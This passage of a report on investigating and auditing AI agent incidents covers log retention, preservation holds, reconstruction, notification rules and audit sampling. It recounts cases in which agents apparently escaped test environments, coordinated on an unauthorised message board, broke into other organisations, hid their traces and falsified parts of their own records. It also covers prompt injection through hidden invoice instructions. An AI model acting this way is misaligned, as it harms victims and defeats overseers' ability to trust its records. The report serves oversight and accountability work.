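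Hugging Face also detected its intrusion without outside help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a language model that sorts security alerts, and a group of related alerts that revealed the break-in. OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test that OpenAI was running on its models, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to shut down a compromised server, but the tests resumed two days later.

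OpenAI held all the records involved in those missed chances, so divided custody between companies doesn't explain them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't know how significant the board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A bank can have the same problem if its payments team knows something that its security team doesn't. Keeping both teams' logs in one store makes them easier to compare, but someone still has to do it.

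### Preservation

Once anyone suspects an incident, the first job is to stop records from expiring. A *preservation hold* is an instruction to suspend normal deletion for particular records. Each party that holds evidence has to apply its own hold, so the later a party is told about the incident, the less time it has to do so before its records are deleted.

The Medicare case shows how quickly the time can run out. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* mentions reports that OpenAI's models had reached public and non-public files on Australian health service websites in June. From the access on 18 June to the notice on 10 September:

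12 days in June + 31 in July + 31 in August + 10 in September = 84 days

With 30-day retention, the log's record of the access would have expired on 18 July, 54 days before the notice, unless someone had placed a hold. With 90-day retention, it would have lasted until 16 September, leaving the government six days after the notice to save it. With 180-day retention, it would have lasted until 15 December.

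Faster notice alone would not have saved the 30-day log. OpenAI learned of the access in August, and even 1 August was 44 days after it happened. The hold had to be in place by 18 July, when OpenAI had no known reason to ask for one. An organisation that wants evidence of incidents like this therefore needs

retention ≥ time to discover + time to notify + time to place the hold

If placing the hold had taken another week, the total would have been 91 days. The six months that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems would have covered it comfortably.

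Anthropic's disclosure gives a similar figure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest events to April, 91 to 120 days before the disclosure on 30 July. If the organisation involved in the April event first heard of it on 30 July, logs kept for 90 days would already have lost the first entries.

Short log retention can also leave a provider unable to determine how an intrusion happened. Microsoft said that because of its log retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of how the Exchange Online intruders took the signing key they used. The State Department's excellent mailbox log could not show this either, because it did not cover Microsoft's own network.

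An organisation sometimes has to preserve evidence before it knows why the evidence matters. When OpenAI shut down the compromised server on 5 July, it kept a copy of the storage before rebuilding the service. The rebuild cleared the agents' message board from the live system, so without the copy, the early messages might have been lost two weeks before anyone connected them to an attack on another company. The bank should copy its agent's working files and memory before it restarts or repairs anything.

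A hold also has to reach every company down the supply chain. Suppose the payee complains on day 25, and the supplier that checked the account uses a model provider that deletes text after 30 days. If the supplier's lawyers take four days to approve the bank's request, the supplier has one day left to pass it on. Under zero data retention, the provider has no text to hold, so the supplier's copy is the only one.

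*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers store complete activity logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs more investigation. It also suggests longer storage from the start where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example with an agent that helps people with financial decisions. The bank has to balance this against its duty to delete personal data. It would find it hard to justify a hold on every conversation from June, but much easier to justify a hold on only the runs that touched a particular account, with a date for review.

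### Reconstruction

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups, and the bank's theft could involve all of them. *System factors* come from how people built the agent, such as a filter that failed to catch hidden instructions. *Contextual factors* come from the task and its surroundings, such as the doctored invoice. *Cognitive errors* are faults in how the agent handled the task, for example if it took text in a document for an order from its user. (The term describes visible behaviour and doesn't assume that the model has a human-like mind.)

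To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, and information about the system's tools. The table applies that list to a bank that has repatriated its records.

| What investigators need | What the bank should have | What other parties still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: prompts, outside text, tool calls, outputs and times | Most of it, if it recorded full text | The model's reasoning, where the provider withholds it; the supplier's log of its own agent |
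| System documentation: exact versions, settings and recent changes | Its own software and settings | How the developer trained the model, and changes to the provider's filters |
| Tool information: permissions, errors, and the tool's state before and after | The calls it sent and the replies it received | The payment service's internal records |

Investigators may also want to replay the incident, which requires the same model version and settings. The bank can save every prompt but can't save a hosted model. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the bank can only test a newer one, which may ignore the hidden instruction. The provider may therefore have to run the test itself, using text the bank sends it.

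Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as an example of missing evidence. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public advisories left out the details needed to determine why the assistant followed the instructions. A customer with good logs could have supplied the email and the assistant's output, but only Microsoft could document which defences failed and how it changed them.

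Hugging Face reconstructed the attack quickly because it held its own logs. It used language models to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally take days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's material from an attacker's. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. A bank that depends on a hosted model to read its logs should find out before an emergency whether the model will accept this kind of material.

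But Hugging Face still couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account at a third company that appeared in OpenAI's investigation.

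Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and that match, but comparing the records probably took little of that time. OpenAI received the alert that led to the discovery only on 19 July, and made the connection the next day. A delegation identifier might not have shortened the delay, since agents that escape their intended environment may also bypass the gateway that attaches the identifier.

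OpenAI then brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI supplied both main datasets: more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. The reviewers found gaps in what they first received, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set for their last visit, on 15 and 16 August.

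OpenAI also limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the removals didn't affect anything important to its conclusions, and it praises the company's openness. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The findings about what the agents did are fairly convincing, but readers have to trust OpenAI that the records are complete.

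The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. In about 7 per cent of those METR evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, always on a small scale. Investigators could use the victim's logs to detect such changes. Because the transcripts were so long, METR's reviewers also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Sometimes a company that nobody thought to ask has the evidence. In early October 2026 the forensics firm Asymmetric Security described how OpenAI's agents collected data from 55 websites, including those of two US government agencies. According to Yeni Şafak, which cites the *Financial Times*, the agents used private accounts at a website-scanning service and deleted records or made them inaccessible. The firm couldn't establish whether they did this to hide or because of the limits of a test. The website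 owners' logs might show only a visit from the scanning service, so the owners would need that service's help to find out who requested the scan.

The Salesloft Drift thefts are the closest of the five cases to the bank's position. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, and many had connected it to their Salesforce accounts. Thieves stole the access tokens for those connections, which let them read customer records without a password. Google's security researchers found that the thieves had deleted some of their search jobs, but the logs remained. Customers who paid for Salesforce's detailed event logs could examine the searches themselves, and Google advised customers to ask Salesforce support for the exact queries.

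Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used its logs to work out what the thieves had taken. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and told its customers on 2 September, ten days after it learned of the theft. But Cloudflare couldn't tell from its logs how the thieves got the Drift tokens. Salesloft's investigators worked that out from Salesloft's systems, where they found that the intrusion had begun months earlier.

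### Containment

Victims can often contain their side of an incident before anyone identifies the source. By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, though it still didn't know whose agents were responsible. The bank can also act alone by cancelling the agent's credentials, blocking payments to the suspect account and having staff process other payments.

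OpenAI's agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network between 13 and 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. OpenAI did not shut down the last related version of the model until 29 July. If the two companies had made the link when OpenAI called on 17 July, OpenAI could perhaps have stopped the tests two days sooner.

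The bank has the same problem if the supplier's agent caused the harm. It can stop sending questions to the supplier, but the supplier's other customers remain exposed until the supplier acts. In the Drift case, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every token on 20 August. Each customer could have disconnected Drift on the first day of the thefts, but most had no reason to until somebody who could see several customers' accounts noticed the pattern.

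Containment can damage the evidence. Restarting an agent may wipe its memory, and revoking an encryption key can stop the log store from accepting new records. If the agent can still send money, the bank should block payments first, then copy the agent's state before making repairs.

### Notification

A party that learns of an incident from its own records may have no legal duty to tell the people affected, while the party with that duty doesn't know about the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the access for at least 10 days, and possibly as many as 40, before it told the government. Until then, the government couldn't check whether the files contained personal data or warn anyone whose data was in them.

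Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. Serious incidents are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

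This duty, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, has no practical effect yet and probably won't cover the agent that pays invoices. If the invoice incident exposed personal data, the bank would normally have 72 hours under the GDPR to tell its data protection authority. EU financial law has its own deadlines for reporting serious technology failures.

If the bank bought its loan agent from a software company, that company has to report a serious incident. Article 26 requires the bank to tell the company immediately, and then the authority. Say the bank discovers on 1 March that the agent has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin, but tells the software company only on 11 March. If the 15 days run from the bank's discovery, as the wording seems to allow, the company has five days left. If the bank built the agent, it has to report itself.

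Even without the bank's logs, the software company can report its product's name and version, similar complaints from other customers, recent changes and what it plans to do. Article 73 lets it send an incomplete report first and complete it later. But without the logs it can't establish which applicants the agent rejected, what information the agent had about them, or whether the bank's staff checked the results, so it would struggle to show whether its system caused the harm. A safety signal from the model provider wouldn't supply those facts.

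The article also requires the provider to investigate without delay, and to inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later study of the causes. The bank and the software company therefore have to coordinate, because a fix by either one could change the evidence.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under the Act. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft code of practice that calls for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A developer that has left all the text with its customers may need their help to reconstruct much of that chain.

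### Terms to agree beforehand

The parties can avoid most of this delay by settling a few questions in their contracts. The most urgent is how partners must respond to a preservation request. The bank could require them to suspend deletion within four hours of a written request that names the relevant identifiers and period, and to confirm that they have done so. Partners shouldn't be able to wait for proof of fault, since the records may be the only proof. The hold could last 90 days and be renewable, and partners should have to pass it on to their own suppliers.

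Each party also needs a security contact who can act at any hour. A customer support desk isn't enough, because its staff can't place a hold and may not recognise the problem. Outsiders need a way to report problems too, since an agent can harm a company that has no contract with the bank. A published security address that someone reads even at weekends would provide this at little cost.

*Emergency read access* lets an investigator see another party's records for a limited time. The parties can create an account for this in advance and keep it disabled until two named people approve its use. The bank might let the model provider read the runs that touched the thief's account for 48 hours, and log every record the provider opens. If the provider's monitoring system stores transcripts that the bank's staff can't read, the agreement should specify who can open them. Rehearsing this twice a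 year would show whether the accounts still work and whether the approvers are still employed by their organisations.

For the records to match when they arrive, the parties should agree which trace and delegation identifiers to keep, record times in UTC, and measure how far apart their clocks are. METR had to reconstruct the times of some events and warns of small errors. Such errors hardly affect a chart of activity over several days, but in the bank's case an error of a few seconds could obscure whether the agent paid before or after the supplier replied.

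Companies may also withhold evidence because they fear it will be used against them. Ezell and colleagues point to uncertainty about liability and the lack of any secure shared system for detailed incident data. A contract can provide that handing over records is not an admission of fault, limit who else may see them, and require a hash of each file at handover so that both sides can later show what they exchanged. The contract can't override a court order or a legal duty to report.

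### Faster answers at home, fewer clues elsewhere

Repatriation helps the bank with its own investigation because it can start searching the agent's prompts within minutes. Hugging Face and the State Department both made good use of local logs without having to ask permission first.

Repatriating logs mostly makes investigation harder for organisations other than the one that holds them. If a thief sends the same doctored invoice to 30 companies that keep their own agents' logs, the model provider has to ask each company to search for the thief's account number, and some won't answer. Bollinger and colleagues argue that cloud companies and model providers can see important traces of agents' activity, but are not currently the ones monitoring AI safety risks. They recommend formal data-sharing arrangements between these companies and independent monitors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*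 (2026) distinguishes between analysing one incident to find its causes and comparing many to find patterns. Repatriation makes comparison harder unless the owners of the logs share what they find.

The bank can lessen this problem by sharing clues instead of logs. It could send the provider the thief's account number and the wording of the hidden instruction, and the provider could pass them to its other customers, who would search their own records. This reveals very little about the bank's business. But it is slower than one central search and misses companies that don't take part.

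A central archive is also less useful if nobody reads it in time. OpenAI had all its own agents' records, but took more than three weeks after the first alert in June to discover what the agents had been doing. The provider's wider view is a better reason to send it clues quickly than to let it keep everyone's text.

Some questions can't be answered without the developer's records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause, work that could take weeks or months. If the bank's agent obeyed the invoice because of something in the model's training, the bank's logs could record each time it happened, but the developer would have to find the cause.

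## Third-party audits of logs that the audited organisation holds

An incident investigator knows that something went wrong, but an auditor has to judge whether the bank's agents behaved properly over several months in which nobody may have complained. The bank also controls most of the evidence, because it chose what its software recorded and which records to keep, and it now chooses what to show the auditor. A dishonest bank could exploit any of these choices, and even an honest one could mislead the auditor by handing over logs from a collector that had failed every night in August without anyone noticing.

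### Five forms of access

| Form of access | What the auditor can verify | What it exposes | How the results could be skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered extract | Whether the supplied records agree with each other and with any outside records | Everything in the extract, which the auditor then holds | The bank picks the period and the records |
| Supervised reading on site | The content of the records the auditor asks to see | Whatever the auditor reads, though no copies need leave | Too little time, limits on notes, or staff who steer the search |
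| Live query access | Patterns across the whole store, as well as single records | Potentially the whole archive | Filters on the auditor's account can hide records |
| Auditor's code run inside the bank | The result of a fixed test on every record | Only the code's output | The bank could run the code on an edited copy |
| Summary statistics | Whether the figures are consistent | Very little | The bank chooses what to count and what to divide by |

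An extract takes the least effort, but it can easily miss a problem. Suppose the bank ran a faulty version of its agent for one day in a 90-day period. If it gives the auditor the logs from one "typical" week, the chance that the week includes that day is about 8 per cent, even if the bank chose the week at random.

Some vendors sell software that prepares the extract. In *TRACCIA*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's platform, which turns telemetry into evidence packages, each with a SHA-256 hash, and matches them to articles of the EU's AI Act. The organisation under audit supplies the telemetry, and the hash wouldn't show whether a package contained the right records.

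Reading on site keeps the text in the building, but at ten minutes a run, one person gets through only 48 runs in an eight-hour day. Live access is much faster, but an empty result may only mean that the auditor's account lacks permission to see the record. The auditor can test this by searching for records it already knows about from another source. The bank can also log the auditor's searches and learn what the auditor suspects.

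An auditor could examine an organisation's logs in much the same way that researchers already study NHS patient records through OpenSAFELY, a British platform. Researchers write their code on dummy data, the platform runs it where the real records are stored, and trained staff check the results before release. An auditor, however, may have to suspect the organisation that holds the data, which OpenSAFELY's researchers don't usually have to do.

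Accurate summary statistics can still mislead. If 30 payments lacked approval, the bank could report the failures as 0.05 per cent of its 60,000 runs or as 7.5 per cent of the 400 payments large enough to need approval. New York City's law on automated hiring tools relies on such statistics. Since July 2023 it has required employers who use these tools to get an independent bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

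### How many runs to read

Suppose a fraction f of runs contain a reportable event, such as a payment without approval. If the auditor reads n runs chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one event is

1 − (1 − f)^n

For events in one run in a thousand, a 95 per cent chance of finding one requires

(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so 2,995 runs

The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the archive, as long as the archive is much larger than the sample. The bank's agents complete 900,000 runs in 90 days, so the auditor would read about 3,000 of them, or one in 300. At ten minutes per run, the reading would take about 500 hours, or roughly a month for three people.

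The formula holds only if the reader recognises every event. A reader who notices only half of them needs 5,990 runs for the same chance of finding one. Rarer events also need larger samples, nearly 30,000 runs if one run in 10,000 contains an event.

If an auditor reads a random sample of 2,995 runs and finds no faults, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below 0.1 per cent. In 900,000 runs, that could still mean almost 900 faults. If only one of those runs contained a bad payment, the sample had about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Reading a random sample is therefore best for finding fairly common faults that nobody thought to look for, while searching every record is better for faults the auditor can define in advance.

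Both methods fail if someone has already removed the evidence. Suppose 900 of the 900,000 runs contained reportable events and an employee deleted all 900 before the audit. The fraction among the remaining runs is zero, so

1 − (1 − 0)^n = 0

for any n. The auditor could read the entire archive and find nothing. If the employee deleted only nine-tenths of the events, a sample of 2,995 would have a 26 per cent chance of finding one of the rest.

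The auditor has to test whether the log is complete before sampling it. Financial auditors do this with company accounts. They check that entries are genuine by tracing them back to invoices, and they look for missing entries by starting from the invoices and checking that each one appears in the accounts. To find missing log entries, an auditor of agents likewise has to start from records that the audited organisation didn't write.

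### An audit of the payment agent

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether every payment the agent made between July and September had approval beforehand.

The auditor first defines the population, meaning the full set of runs that the audit covers. If the bank counts only runs that finished normally, it leaves out any that crashed just after sending money. The auditor should include every run that could have led to a payment, including failed attempts and retries. The auditor should also ask the payment service which credentials could send instructions for the bank, because an old credential that nobody mentioned might belong to a second agent. In this example, the bank's log lists 60,000 runs, of which 48,203 led to a payment.

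To test completeness, the auditor gets a statement directly from the payment service, because the bank could edit a copy that it forwarded. The statement shows 48,210 payments. The totals differ by seven, but matching the payments one by one reveals more:

48,203 payments in the log − 2 that the service never made + 9 missing from the log = 48,210

The bank's files show that staff made six of the nine missing payments by hand through the same account. The other three fall between 02:00 and 08:00 on 14 August, when the log has no entries. A broken collector probably explains the gap, but the auditor can't tell whether anyone approved those three payments. Such doubts are hard to resolve from ordinary telemetry because, as Mishra and Sharad point out, a missing delegation looks the same as missing telemetry.

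Runs that didn't lead to a payment are harder to check because the payment service has no record of them. The supplier's invoices and the model provider's token counts give a rough total of runs. An auditor who plans ahead can also become an ordinary customer of the bank and submit test invoices, including some that the agent should reject. If the bank's software fails to log one run in twenty, 60 test invoices have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the problem. Test invoices are less useful for detecting an employee who deletes only the embarrassing runs.

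Next, the bank must give the auditor a checkpoint of the whole log before the auditor picks 2,995 runs at random. Otherwise the bank could alter the chosen runs unnoticed. The auditor also reads the 50 largest payments but leaves them out of any estimate of the overall failure rate because they aren't a random selection.

The auditor then compares each sampled run with outside records. Suppose the log shows an approval for every payment, but in three runs the payment service received the instruction several minutes before the approval, too long a gap for a clock error to explain. Scaling up from three in 2,995 gives an estimate of about 60 such runs among the 60,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 176. Now that the auditor knows what to look for, a program can compare the two times for every matched payment and replace the estimate with a count.

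Finally, the report has to describe what the auditor could not see, which here includes the six hours without a log, the approvals for three payments, the model's reasoning, and how the supplier's agent checked the accounts. Financial auditors qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when they can't get enough evidence. This auditor could reasonably report on the payments it matched, but shouldn't claim that every payment had approval.

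### What the research says about developers

Research on access for AI auditors has mostly concerned the companies that develop models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors learn too little by prompting a model and reading its answers, and that they should also have access to its internal workings and to documents, code and data about how the developer built and deployed it.

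*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited review of particular systems to continuous checking that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims about whether developers can control their models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work for a living.

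The bank's auditor can use some of this work, particularly the point about deception, but mostly needs logs, approvals and payment statements, and can do a useful audit without seeing inside the model. An auditor of the model's developer needs training records and test results, which the bank doesn't have.

### What the laws require

Illinois has the strongest audit rule of the recent US AI laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, and that it goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring annual independent audits. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only US AI law that requires third-party audits, which seems to overlook New York City's hiring law.

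The audits start in 2028. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bank would be exempt unless it trained such a model itself. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risks and publishing information about them.

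The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict notes and copies. The audit report must describe the information that the auditor reviewed, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

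The Act's audit provisions place duties on developers, not on their customers. A developer that must give an auditor "all materials" still can't hand over a log that only its customer holds. An auditor assessing how well Anthropic monitors misuse for customers that keep their own records could test the scanner on invented transcripts and count the alerts it has produced. The auditor would need a customer's permission to find out what the scanner missed in that customer's real traffic.

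From 2029, California's AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before they conduct a "covered" audit, which is one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A deploying organisation could face such an audit if another state law required it to have those controls. AB 1405 doesn't give auditors a right to any records, but it requires them to report material gaps in their evidence or access, so an auditor would have to disclose a gap like the missing six hours on 14 August.

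Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). She sees AB 1405 and another California bill, SB 813, as preparation for later audit requirements.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 creates no legal duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It fills a single page (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The companies agree to have an external auditor or evaluator check whether their controls work. But according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The headline of Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, refers to a "giant loophole" in the deal. Desai runs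 a company that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules.

None of these texts appears to give an auditor a right to logs that a customer holds. Other laws may provide one. Banking supervisors can generally inspect a bank's records. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, when an EU bank buys technology services that support critical or important functions, the contract must let the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor inspect the supplier. If the payee-checking service falls under that rule, the bank's auditor could see more of the supplier's log. Otherwise, access depends on what the parties have agreed.

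### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems in October. They can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models.

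Even this unusually deep access therefore does not include customers' records, so when the bank takes its logs back from Anthropic, it removes nothing METR could have read under this agreement. The loss for developer audits is probably smaller than it first appears, though an evaluator with customers' consent might have learned something from a central archive.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for third-party evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the top tier. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions in METR's reports but can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions.

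OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators get access to some of OpenAI's internal resources, depending on what each assessment needs. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

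Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. One claim it will assess is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A random sample can't establish this, because finding no attempts in it would only show that they are rare. Apollo would also have to test whether OpenAI's monitoring covers all internal use and detects subversion when it happens.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The bank's auditor should ask for similar terms. The bank could remove customers' names from the report, but the auditor could tell readers if a redaction removed important evidence.

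### Who chooses and pays the auditor

These publication terms came out of difficult negotiations. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve full reports. One idea for preventing leaks was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. That might protect secrets, but it could make staff less willing to talk.

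Money can also affect an auditor's judgement. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, and Anthropic paid for the work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

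The Illinois Act forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids making payment depend on the audit's result. AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing their own work. They also can't assign anyone who, within the past year, had a major role in the audited activity as an employee of the audited organisation. Both laws still let the audited organisation pay the auditor, and under the Illinois Act the developer also chooses the auditor.

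An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. Pollution readings are simpler than agent logs, and the researchers changed several things at once, but a regulator or industry body could copy the design by assigning auditors to banks from an approved list.

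An independent auditor also needs enough people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory, and compares them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. The comparison is fair, although a small team with good questions can still find serious problems.

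### Protecting what the auditor reads

The bank's logs contain customers' invoices, suppliers' business information and sometimes legal advice. An auditor who takes a copy away becomes another outside party holding that data. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, so the bank might delete an invoice after 30 days while its auditor still has to keep a copy.

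The auditor can reduce the exposure by working in stages. Its code first checks all 60,000 runs inside the bank and returns only the identifiers of suspicious ones. If it flags 17, a person reads them on the bank's premises, with customers' names replaced by codes. Someone must also read the random sample, so some exposure remains, but more than nine-tenths of the text stays unread. The auditor could keep its notes and a hash of each record instead of the text. It's unclear whether that would satisfy AB 1405's ten-year rule, since a hash is of little use as evidence once the bank has deleted the record.

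The bank will want to inspect the code before it runs, because a careless or malicious program could copy confidential text into its output. The bank will also learn from the code what the auditor is testing for, so it should hand over its checkpoint before seeing the code. The auditor then has to confirm that the code ran on the records the checkpoint covers and not on an edited copy, perhaps by watching the run or using attested hardware.

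A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the bank prove the result of a calculation without revealing the data behind it. For example, the bank could prove that every payment in the log behind the checkpoint has an approval with an earlier time. Such proofs are practical for simple comparisons, but they still take a great deal of computation for a task like having a language model read thousands of transcripts. They also would not detect a payment that never reached the log.

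Every method that keeps people from reading the text of the logs can also miss problems that nobody thought to check for. Code can find late approvals if its author thought to look for them, but a person reading the same run might also notice that the agent had begun telling suppliers that a manager had approved their invoices when no manager had seen them.
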